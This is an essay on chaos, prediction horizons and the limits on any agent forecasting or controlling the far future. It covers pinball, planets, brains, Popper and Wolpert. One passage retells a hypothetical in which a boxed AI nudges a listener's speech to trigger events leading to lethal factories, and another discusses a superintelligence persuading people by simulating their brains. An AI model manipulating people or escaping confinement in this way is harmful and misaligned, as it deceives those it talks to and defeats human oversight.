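# Can Any Agent Predict or Control the Long-Run Future of a Chaotic World?

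## What it would mean to predict or control the long run

Philosophers, physicists and forecasters disagree about whether any agent, however well informed, could predict the state of the world centuries or millennia ahead, or bring about a state it chose. The dispute is partly about physics, since many natural systems magnify small disturbances, and partly about human societies, whose members learn, react to forecasts and change their minds.

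Discussions usually start from an intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). It knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and it can analyse all these data. For such a being "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace's model was astronomy, which had successfully predicted the return of a comet. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and the comet came back. Laplace held that the path of a molecule of air is as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is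 human ignorance.

Laplace thought the human mind would keep moving towards the vast intelligence but always remain "infinitely removed" from it. He also warned that in the "moral sciences", where each inference follows only probably from the last, error must eventually become more likely than truth as the consequences become more remote. Similarly, if a report passes through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, the chance that it arrives intact is below one in eight.

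Unlike Laplace's intelligence, a real agent has to measure the world with limited precision, compute with machinery that is itself part of the world, and act amid disturbances it did not foresee. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, considered a physical version of that intelligence and concluded that quantum mechanics, chaos, the incompleteness results of logic and physical limits on computation considerably reduce its powers. That leaves open how much of the far future such an agent could still predict or control.

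### What there is to predict

Forecasting tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) illustrates this with a rubber duck in a raging river. Nobody can say exactly where the duck will be far downstream, because a slight shift in its starting position leads to a quite different course. The bed of the river is another matter: it depends on terrain, erosion and the volume of water, and the turbulence hardly affects it. A meteorologist follows the duck and a climatologist the river. Hence forecasters can say little about the weather more than two weeks ahead, yet they are confident that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide will warm the planet by roughly 2 to 4 degrees Celsius. (Svante Arrhenius arrived at 2 to 5 degrees in 1896, with some luck, since his mistakes cancelled out.)

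The duck's course is an exact path, while the climatologist forecasts statistics such as averages, ranges and frequencies. A forecaster may also want to know which of several broad outcomes the world will reach. If a ball is bouncing over ground with two deep hollows, a forecaster may be unable to trace the bounces but still easily see which hollow the ball will end in. Or the forecaster may know everything about both hollows and have no idea which one the ball will end in. When people think about the very long run, they often care most about broad outcomes, such as whether civilisation survives, rather than details like who governs which country in a given year.

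Statistics can also be hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe systems whose statistical patterns drift unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. The change in climate averages is foreseeable because the added carbon dioxide is a large and known influence.

### Prediction, influence and control

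Predicting an event means knowing something about it in advance. Astronomers can predict eclipses, for example, but cannot change them. An agent influences the future if it makes a difference to what happens, even if it cannot foresee or choose that difference. Control requires more than influence, because the agent must make an intended outcome more likely across the disturbances that may occur.

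The best-known example in the subject is a case of influence without control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a butterfly that flaps its wings in Argentina and a tornado that strikes Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, there is no tornado. But a meteorologist who released the butterfly on purpose would gain no power over the weather in Texas, because they couldn't tell whether the release would cause a storm, prevent one or move it elsewhere. The same may be true of many human acts, so the fact that an act changes the far future is not evidence that anyone could have used it to choose that future.

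An agent can sometimes control a system without predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It repeatedly measures the temperature and corrects any deviation, which engineers call feedback. The research group AI Impacts raises the possibility that humans are both unpredictable and controllable, if the controller's signals act on them faster than chaos magnifies a deviation. People disagree about how much control is possible without prediction. The essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the ball's unpredictability limits how skilled any player can be, but a reader replied that the calculation describes a table where nobody is using the flippers.

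### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos is behaviour of a rule-governed system in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes are unrelated. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961, when he reran a simulation of the atmosphere from almost identical starting values and got entirely different weather. The simulation involved no randomness, and identical starting values would have produced identical weather, so chaos is compatible with strict determinism. It is no obstacle to Laplace's intelligence, which has no error for chaos to magnify, but it is a problem for any agent whose knowledge is inexact. As Heninger and Johnson put it, even if exact knowledge of the present gives exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of the present need not give even approximate knowledge of the future.

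The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, then after a time t it has grown to about δe^(λt). Suppose the forecast stays useful as long as the error is below some tolerance Δ. It fails at the time T when

δe^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

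If Δ is the system's whole range of variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, stress that T depends only weakly on the initial error δ. The error enters only through its logarithm, so the rate λ largely determines the horizon.

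The doubling map is a simple example of this. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.2 (1.2 without the 1). Any small error doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2, about 0.69 per step. If a forecaster knows x to one part in a trillion, forty steps multiply the error by 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and it then fills the whole range. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a quadrillion, extends the forecast by only about ten steps. To see a thousand steps ahead, the forecaster would need to know x to about 301 decimal places.

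This happens because, in binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the binary point, so the next digit becomes the first. A forecaster who knows only the first forty digits has none left after forty steps.

The map also gives an exact example of influence without control. If an agent adds 2^(−40), just under a trillionth, to the starting value, then thirty-nine steps later the number is exactly one half away from where it would have been, and so in the other half of the range. But if the agent cannot read the fortieth digit, the odds of ending in the left half are even with or without the nudge. From almost any start, the number spends half its time in each half of the range, and a forecaster can give even odds for step one thousand as safely as for step fifty.

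Under the formula, a longer forecast requires a smaller initial error, but there is no absolute limit on its length. Mu, Duan and Qin (2025) note in *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction* that in the three-equation model of convection Lorenz published in 1963, a forecast of any chosen length is possible in theory if the initial error is small enough. According to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, errors in the position and intensity of low-pressure weather systems double about every three days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in observation would add a month to the forecast. Over a century, the error would double some 12,000 times, so a forecast that far ahead would need an initial error with more than 3,600 zeros after the decimal point. Quantum uncertainty rules out such precision, however good the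 instruments. Real weather may be even harder to predict, since Lorenz argued in 1969 for a finite limit that no reduction of the initial error can extend.

The exponent λ is an average, not a rate that applies everywhere, and errors may shrink for a while before they grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an uncertainty that grows fourfold, then threefold, falls to a third, then grows fourfold and twofold. That is a factor of 32 over five steps, or an average of one doubling per step. Strictly, λ also describes only infinitesimal errors over very long times. In turbulent fluids the growth rate depends on the size of the error. *Predictability in the large* reports that it rises steeply as the error gets smaller, so better measurement extends the forecast less than the simple formula implies.

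Even Laplace's intelligence could not always predict the long run by a general procedure. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The digits of the ball's starting position serve as a computer program's data, the bumpers shift and alter those digits, and the ball leaves the box only if the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs halt, so none can tell whether the ball gets out, even if its starting position is known perfectly. However, the machine requires a position with infinitely many digits, and in a finite system one could in principle list every configuration. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, calls such results profound but sees no implications in them for humans. Moore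 thinks it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. For an agent with real instruments, ordinary measurement error becomes a problem much sooner.

### Attractors and coarse-graining

Even when errors grow exponentially, a forecaster can often rule out some outcomes, because most of the systems in this debate have attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points, which together form its basin. It may be a single resting state, a cycle like that of a clock hand, or a mixture of rhythms that never quite line up, as with the tides. Chaotic systems have a further kind of attractor, on which the motion stays within bounds and never repeats. Lorenz's 1963 model has an attractor of this kind, with two lobes like a pair of wings. A forecaster can exclude every state off the attractor for as long as the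 model runs, but still be unable to say which lobe the system will occupy at a distant date. Near-term predictability depends on where the system starts. Palmer follows small rings of neighbouring starting states and finds that the states in some rings stay close together, while a ring placed almost midway between the lobes soon spreads so widely that no forecast is possible.

If a system has only one attractor, an agent can predict its long-run character without knowing where it started. If it has several, its long-run character depends on which basin of attraction it starts in. The effects of small pushes fade deep inside a basin, but near a boundary a small push can permanently determine the outcome. An agent who knows where the boundary is may therefore be able to choose which attractor the system reaches.

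Coarse-graining is the other way to predict beyond the horizon. It means describing a system by a few averaged quantities and ignoring the fine detail, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. In the 1960s Syukuro Manabe modelled the atmosphere above a single location as a column with a temperature and a water content at each height, doubled the carbon dioxide, and let the column settle into a new balance between incoming and outgoing energy. Quanta Magazine reports that the warming so far, at least 1.2 degrees, is almost exactly what his model implies for the carbon dioxide people have added. He could leave out the weather because the energy balance constrains the average temperature whatever the weather does.

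Such quantities do not exist for every system. If we record only which half of the range the doubling map is in, the results look like a series of coin tosses, because the discarded digits determine what comes next. In climate science, clouds depend on microscopic processes but affect the global average, and they remain the largest source of uncertainty. Anyone who hopes to forecast civilisation over millennia needs to find averages that behave like Manabe's.

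### Chaotic systems and complex ones

"Chaotic" and "complex" mean different things, though writers on the long run often use them interchangeably. The doubling map is chaotic even though it has only one variable and one fixed rule. A complex system has many interacting parts, and in the cases that matter most here the parts also adapt, as when firms copy rivals, voters respond to polls, or armies study the last war. A complex system need not be chaotic, because its parts may damp each other's deviations, as buyers and sellers sometimes do when a price moves.

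No one has measured a Lyapunov exponent for human history, and the idea probably does not apply, because the formula presupposes a fixed rule and a known list of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any growth in uncertainty can be made to fit an exponential curve, and that chaotic mechanisms are hard to identify from a data record alone, such as the hourly price of hog futures. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a definition of chaos even for their own models. Applying chaos theory to history therefore requires either a physical route by which weather or molecular noise alters human events, or evidence that societies magnify small differences in a similar way. Adaptation creates a difficulty separate from the growth of measurement errors, because the rules change while the forecast is running, sometimes because of the forecast.

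### Four views

There are four main positions in this debate. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence, an agent of unlimited cognitive ability that still obeys physical law, could predict. Another view is that nobody can forecast a society from within, because they would also have to foresee future knowledge and people's reactions to forecasts. Defenders of control reply that an agent who keeps observing and correcting a system can hold it near a chosen state without knowing its distant future. The most optimistic view is that growing knowledge and power will let us predict or control the long run. Seneca expressed an early form of this hope in a line about comets that Laplace later quoted: "posterity will be astonished that truths so clear had escaped us."

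## The view that chaos sets a limit no intelligence can pass

Heninger and Johnson dispute the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at almost everything, though they agree that it would at many tasks. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. At chess, the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997. According to the page, pinball differs from both because nobody, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will be after more than a few bounces.

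The argument for such a limit is that predictions always contain some error, and chaos magnifies it. Instruments have finite precision, calculations introduce rounding errors, theories may fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, and outside forces disturb the system. A more capable agent could reduce many of these errors but could not remove the noise at very small scales. Since the prediction horizon depends only on the logarithm of the remaining error, Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

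Quantum mechanics and heat are both sources of this noise. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its momentum can be. For heat, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) appeals to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches individual gas molecules and opens a gate only for the fast ones. The demon could heat one container and cool another without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. AI Impacts infers that no agent bound by that law can follow the thermal motion of atoms in detail. This inference is a little too strong, because physicists usually hold that the demon could make its measurements but would have to use energy to do so. Even so, the exact state of a roomful of air is far out of reach.

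### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) used an idealised pinball table to show how quickly such small errors matter. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

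Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. If the first path misses the disk's centre by a distance b, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where

b = R sin θ.

The second ball strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies

db = R cos θ dθ.

A ball that strikes at θ leaves at an angle 2θ to the line along which it came, so the two paths now diverge by 2dθ. When the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

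2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5 centimetres, which gives a factor of 5. Twelve bounces multiply the separation by 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. The true growth is faster, because the calculation leaves out errors in the ball's velocity and treats every hit as head-on.

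Heninger says quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but the quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball is much finer. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, puts it at about 10^(−17) metres, if the uncertainty is split evenly between position and momentum. With that precision, the ball's path would be predictable for about 22 bounces instead of 12. It would be predictable for about 48 if the starting precision were the Planck length, about 10^(−35) metres, below which many physicists think distance has no meaning. Heninger's figure of 12 bounces is therefore too low, but correcting his starting point by seven orders of magnitude adds only ten bounces, which rather supports his argument.

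Treating the ball as a quantum object does not help either. Heninger notes that the ball's wave function spreads at the same rate as the classical error. After about a dozen bounces, the wave function covers much of the table, and quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

Givental ran a similar test at the Planck scale. He simulated a ball on a square table 4 metres wide with a disk of radius 1 metre in the middle. Then he enlarged the disk by 10^(−35) metres and launched the ball again from exactly the same position at the same velocity. The two paths separated visibly between the 29th and 30th hits on the disk. At 20 metres per second, that took nine seconds. He estimates that in air, where a molecule collides about five billion times a second, an uncertainty of this size makes its path meaningless after about a hundredth of a microsecond.

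He draws a stronger conclusion than Heninger and Johnson do. If lengths below the Planck scale have no physical meaning, the exact starting point that Laplace's intelligence was supposed to know does not exist, and neither does an exact classical path. However, he exempts systems in which errors grow slowly. In a non-chaotic system, a Planck-scale uncertainty would remain microscopic for longer than the age of the universe.

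### Planets and black holes

Laplace took astronomy as his model of prediction, but the planets' orbits are chaotic too. Jacques Laskar discovered this in 1989 using averaged equations, which follow the slow changes in the shape and tilt of each orbit and leave out the planet's position along it. Other astronomers then confirmed the result with the full equations, as *Chaos in the Solar System* recounts. For the inner planets, *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) gives a Lyapunov time of around five million years, so a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time.

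At that rate, an error of one metre grows to nearly 500,000 kilometres after 100 million years, and an error of one Planck length grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 530 million years. The Sun has about five billion years left, so no agent could use measurements made today to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit for most of that time. But over a few thousand years, the errors hardly grow at all. Chaos limits prediction only on the timescale of the system in question. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the Earth's mantle, which may be chaotic but probably has a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years.

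Chaos could eventually destroy some of the planets. Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, simulated 2,501 possible futures of the solar system. According to *Earth-Venus smash-up possible in 3.5 billion years* (2009), 25 of them ended in severe disruption. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* reports that in one of these Mercury hit Venus after about 1.76 billion years, in three others Mercury fell into the Sun, and in another Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth after about 3.34 billion years.

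Laskar and Gastineau started 201 further runs from this near miss, each with a slightly different path for Mars. IMCCE, Laskar's institute in Paris, reports that Mars left the solar system in 5 runs and that the other 196 ended in collisions within 100 million years. These included 29 between Mars and the Earth, 18 between Venus and the Earth, and one between Mercury and the Earth. Nobody could have predicted from the near miss which bodies would collide, but a forecast that some planet would be lost would have been right in all 201 runs.

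The odds of disruption also look fairly stable. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) combined new simulations with earlier ones for a total of 9,601. The logarithm of how often Mercury's orbit became unstable rose linearly between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now. *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008) reports that in 1,001 runs, the shapes and tilts of the inner planets' orbits closely followed a simple family of probability curves.

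Three bodies of similar mass can be much less predictable than the planets. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three equal masses released from rest in 1,212 arrangements. They computed each motion until one body escaped, then ran the calculation backwards. Newton's equations work in both directions, so an accurate enough calculation should return to its starting point. At ordinary computer precision, about half of the calculations failed to return, and halving the number of failures took about ten extra decimal places. Applying this trend to three black holes, each of a million solar masses and about three light-years apart, they concluded that up to 5 percent of such systems would be unpredictable even if the only errors were as small as the Planck length.

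That figure was for systems with no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) expected rotation to make the motion less chaotic but found the opposite. With typical amounts of rotation, the unpredictable share rose to about 30 percent for black holes and about half for bodies the size of dust grains. They also found that outside disturbances usually matter more than quantum uncertainty. One Sun-like star 1,000 parsecs (about 3,300 light-years) away shifts the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres, and leaving it out is enough to spoil the forecast for 49 to 77 percent of the systems.

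Even at Planck-length precision, a large share of these systems remain predictable. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports that a map of three-body outcomes still shows both regular and chaotic regions when magnified beyond the Planck length. A system that starts inside a regular region ends the same way despite any microscopic disturbance. Boekholt and colleagues also found that crude and precise calculations often gave different lifetimes for the same starting arrangement, but the overall distributions of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable.

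### When the statistics fail as well

Heninger and Johnson argue that some chaotic systems do not have predictable statistics. If an agent could always predict the statistics, the limit set by chaos would matter less, because many plans require only the odds of each outcome.

In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A gambler betting on a coin whose bias drifts chaotically over the years can estimate the current odds from recent tosses, but the odds ten years from now are as hard to forecast as any other chaotic quantity. The gambler could average the bias over all time, but that would be little help in betting on a particular year.

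A multistable system has several attractors, and near a basin boundary a difference too small to measure can determine all the later statistics. Non-stationary and multistable systems may therefore have no reliable coarse-grained model. Some regularities can survive, and Heninger and Johnson mention the distribution of energy across the scales of a turbulent fluid. Heninger and Johnson do not show how many of the systems people care about are non-stationary or multistable. AI Impacts says that chaos in a distribution is much harder to establish than chaos in a path, and makes no strong claim about whether it occurs in the brain.

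The forecaster may also have the wrong model, and a small error in it can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Biologists use a simple model of a population that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). If r is 3.82, the numbers wander chaotically. If r is 3.83, they settle into a repeating cycle of roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A forecaster who knew the starting value perfectly but mistook one value of r for the other, an error of about a quarter of a percent, would get even the long-run frequencies wrong. But an equally small change from 3.83 to 3.84 hardly matters, since the numbers still settle into a cycle of three with slightly different values.

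Astronomers ran into this problem with Mercury. In *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), Laskar recalls removing general relativity from his averaged equations, expecting the system to become more stable. Instead, Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of 1,000 runs. With relativity included, the estimated chance of catastrophe was about 1 percent. The usual explanation is that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable when it turns at the same rate as one of the rhythms set by Jupiter. Relativity makes the orbit turn slightly faster, which keeps the two rates apart.

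Simulations can leave out influences other than relativity, and most have treated the solar system as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, ran several thousand simulations that included passing stars. The stars raised the odds of instability for Mercury by roughly 50 to 80 percent, and gave the Earth about a 0.2 percent chance of a planetary collision or ejection over five billion years. Pluto, which had seemed completely stable, had about a 5 percent chance of becoming unstable. These results depend heavily on the single strongest encounter, whose expected strength is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Abbot, Webber and colleagues (2023), in *Mercury's chaotic secular evolution as a subdiffusive process*, found that a standard simplified model, which treats the drift in Mercury's orbit as a random walk,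 greatly underestimates the chance of instability within the next five billion years.

Model error is weaker evidence for a fixed limit than quantum noise is. Astronomers found and corrected these mistakes, and a more intelligent agent would presumably make fewer. But it still could not test its theories against five billion years of data before relying on them.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence. This would require the brain to amplify microscopic noise until it affects behaviour. If the noise averages out at some level in between, as it does in the bits of a computer, it does not affect anything above that level. If human behaviour were completely regular, noise in atoms and molecules would have little effect on history except through things like the weather.

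AI Impacts reviews the evidence scale by scale, mostly following a 2003 survey. The evidence is weakest for molecules. European robins seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in the eye, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence of anything similar in the human brain. The evidence is much better for single neurons. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic firing, and experiments show similar behaviour, although some used unnaturally strong stimulation. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

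The same neurons may be chaotic in one situation and regular in another. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but it switches to a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognises a smell it has learned.

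The evidence for chaos in the brain as a whole is ambiguous, and researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or ordinary noise. The clearest chaos occurs during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, knowing the state a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by six to ten seconds. But brain activity during a seizure is not typical of brain activity when people make decisions.

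Chaos clearly occurs in nervous systems, but nobody has traced every step from molecular noise to a human choice. AI Impacts concedes that the answer is less clear than it had hoped, but concludes that complete prediction or control of a brain is impossible. That is probably true of a complete, moment-by-moment forecast, but behaviour could still be predictable in the respects that matter to other people. One reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that human brains reliably manage unlikely feats, such as travelling to the Moon and surviving in Antarctica. The reader argued that whatever makes this possible cannot depend on the unpredictable details of chaos, but accepted that nobody could forecast one person's exact thoughts days ahead.

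### From prediction to planning

Heninger ends the pinball essay by claiming that if "you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. Heninger and Johnson say more cautiously that intelligence becomes much less useful when it cannot improve predictions.

The claim is convincing for some plans. AI Impacts describes a story people tell about advanced AI, in which a machine confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. If the machine acts only once and every link has to go as planned, a single chaotic link is enough to ruin the plan. Similarly, if an exact simulation of someone's brain stopped matching the person within a second, a superintelligence could not find the perfect way to persuade them by testing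 thousands of messages on it. It might still persuade them without a simulation, as people do.

AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs supposedly involve longer-term goals. This is weak evidence, since people may get leadership jobs because of other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that humans helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

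Unpredictability rules out planning only under three assumptions, which physics does not supply. The agent's goal must depend on the exact path rather than on a broader outcome that many paths share, the agent must be unable to correct the system as it goes along, and there must be no calmer route to the same goal. The last two assumptions fail in Heninger's own account of expert pinball players, who catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back. The writer Gwern built a reply on this point. One reviewer of *You can't predict a game of pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion for this reason.

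## The view that societies cannot be predicted from within

Several writers argue that societies would be unpredictable even if nothing in nature were chaotic, because people learn from forecasts and from one another. A pinball, by contrast, follows the same laws whatever anyone forecasts about it. These arguments concern a forecaster that is part of the world it forecasts, whereas Laplace's intelligence seems to observe the universe from outside.

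### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the best-known of these arguments in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was his name for the belief that social scientists should predict history by discovering its laws or trends, and Marxism was one of his main targets. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument, which has five steps:

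1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

Few people would dispute the first step. Nuclear weapons and contraceptives changed history, and both depended on discoveries. Popper considered the second step decisive, because we cannot anticipate today "what we shall know only tomorrow". Masrani illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In the Old Stone Age, a forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then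 realises that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody is going to invent it later.

Popper also developed a formal proof, using a method he credited to Alan Turing. It concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. To know a result in advance, the predictor would have to do the work that leads to it, and by then it would already have the result.

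These arguments show that nobody can describe a radically new idea before anyone has had it. But people can still predict some things about future knowledge. A company starting a three-year drug trial cannot know the result, but it can predict that in three years it will know whether the drug works, and it can prepare for either answer. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads without conceiving of the wheel.

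The third step is also weaker than it looks, because a quantity can depend entirely on unpredictable events and still be predictable. Suppose gamblers make a million separate bets of one pound on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red. Nobody can predict a single spin, yet the casino will almost certainly make between £24,000 and £30,000. However, the spins are independent and each matters very little, whereas a single discovery, such as nuclear fission, can change much of what follows. Popper's argument is therefore strongest against detailed forecasts. Against broad ones, it works only if the outcome is sensitive to which discoveries people make.

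Popper rejected predictions of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. He accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Economists, for example, use such predictions to test their theories.

Masrani uses the argument against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a moral priority. Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that the same reasoning would make climate policy pointless. The climate in 2100 depends partly on future batteries and carbon-capture methods, and on how many countries adopt them, and Popper's argument implies that nobody can predict any of these. People nevertheless make sensible plans about the climate. Daniel concluded that the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder to predict than the climate, but that the difference is one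 of degree.

Masrani answers that climate scientists rely on laws and longtermists on trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravitation will still hold then, whereas a trend can stop at any time. Masrani's example is *The Population Bomb*, which predicted famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and technology would not improve. He makes the same complaint about Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimates of how many people will ever live, which multiply a number of centuries by a number of lives per century. Their six scenarios range from 10^14 to 10^45 future lives.

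Climate forecasts depend on both laws and trends. Physics determines roughly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but the amount that people emit depends on inventions and politics. Scientists therefore make a separate forecast for each of several emission paths, and these are the conditional predictions that Popper allowed. So Daniel is right that people can plan without predicting inventions, though they do need something as dependable as the physics, as Masrani argues. Physical laws set some outer limits on civilisation over millennia, such as the speed of light and the lifetime of the Sun, but leave an enormous range of outcomes open.

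In *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, forum contributor MichaelA (2021) objected that we often predict what people will do even when they know relevant things that we don't. For example, a chess novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. However, MichaelA accepted that nobody has clearly shown they can beat chance at predicting the features of the far future that matter for decisions.

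### Predicting the predictor

Suppose a forecaster must display on a screen at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on or off at noon. A simple switch connected to the screen then sets the lamp to the opposite state. The displayed forecast will be wrong, however intelligent the forecaster is and however much it knows about the switch.

The forecaster could defeat the switch by keeping its forecast secret, but the forecast would still be in its memory or on its screen, and so would itself be a fact about the universe. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute used this to prove that no forecaster inside the universe can answer every question correctly. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) covers prediction, observation and memory together, because all three involve setting up a device and getting an answer to a question.

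Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In a history u, X(u) is the way the device is set up, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity the device is supposed to predict, such as whether it is cloudy at noon. The device "infers" Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

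Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

This definition is undemanding, because it counts a correct answer even if the device reaches it by accident. But if Γ is the device's own answer Y, and γ is −1, the device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible. So for every device, there is at least one thing it cannot infer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a physical version of the argument. A computer is asked to show at eleven o'clock whether the universe will be outside a certain group of states at noon. The group contains every noon state that follows from an eleven o'clock state in which the computer shows "yes". If the computer shows "yes", the universe will be in the group at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside the group, so that answer is wrong too,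 provided that different states never lead to the same later state, as is the case in classical physics. The proof needs no chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the universe is finite, the computer has unlimited power, and its programmer has given it the correct answer in advance.

His second theorem concerns two devices, which he calls Bob and Alice. Suppose that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other, so that neither restricts the questions the other can consider. If Bob could infer Alice's answer, he could be set to answer "Is Alice's answer yes?" If Alice could infer Bob's, she could be set to answer "Is Bob's answer no?" Both can be right only if

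Y(Bob) = Y(Alice) and Y(Alice) = −Y(Bob),

and no pair of answers satisfies both equations. In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert calls this, only half seriously, a "monotheism theorem".

The theorems also apply to control, which Wolpert defines more strictly than usual. A device controls a quantity only if it can force the quantity to take any possible value and also correctly report what it has done. Under this definition, no device can control itself, and no two independent devices can control each other.

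Wolpert also considers devices that are right only some of the time. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. If two independent devices each have two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies at predicting each other cannot exceed 1/4. Both could score 1/2, which means being right three times out of four. But if one predicted the other perfectly, the other could do no better than a coin toss.

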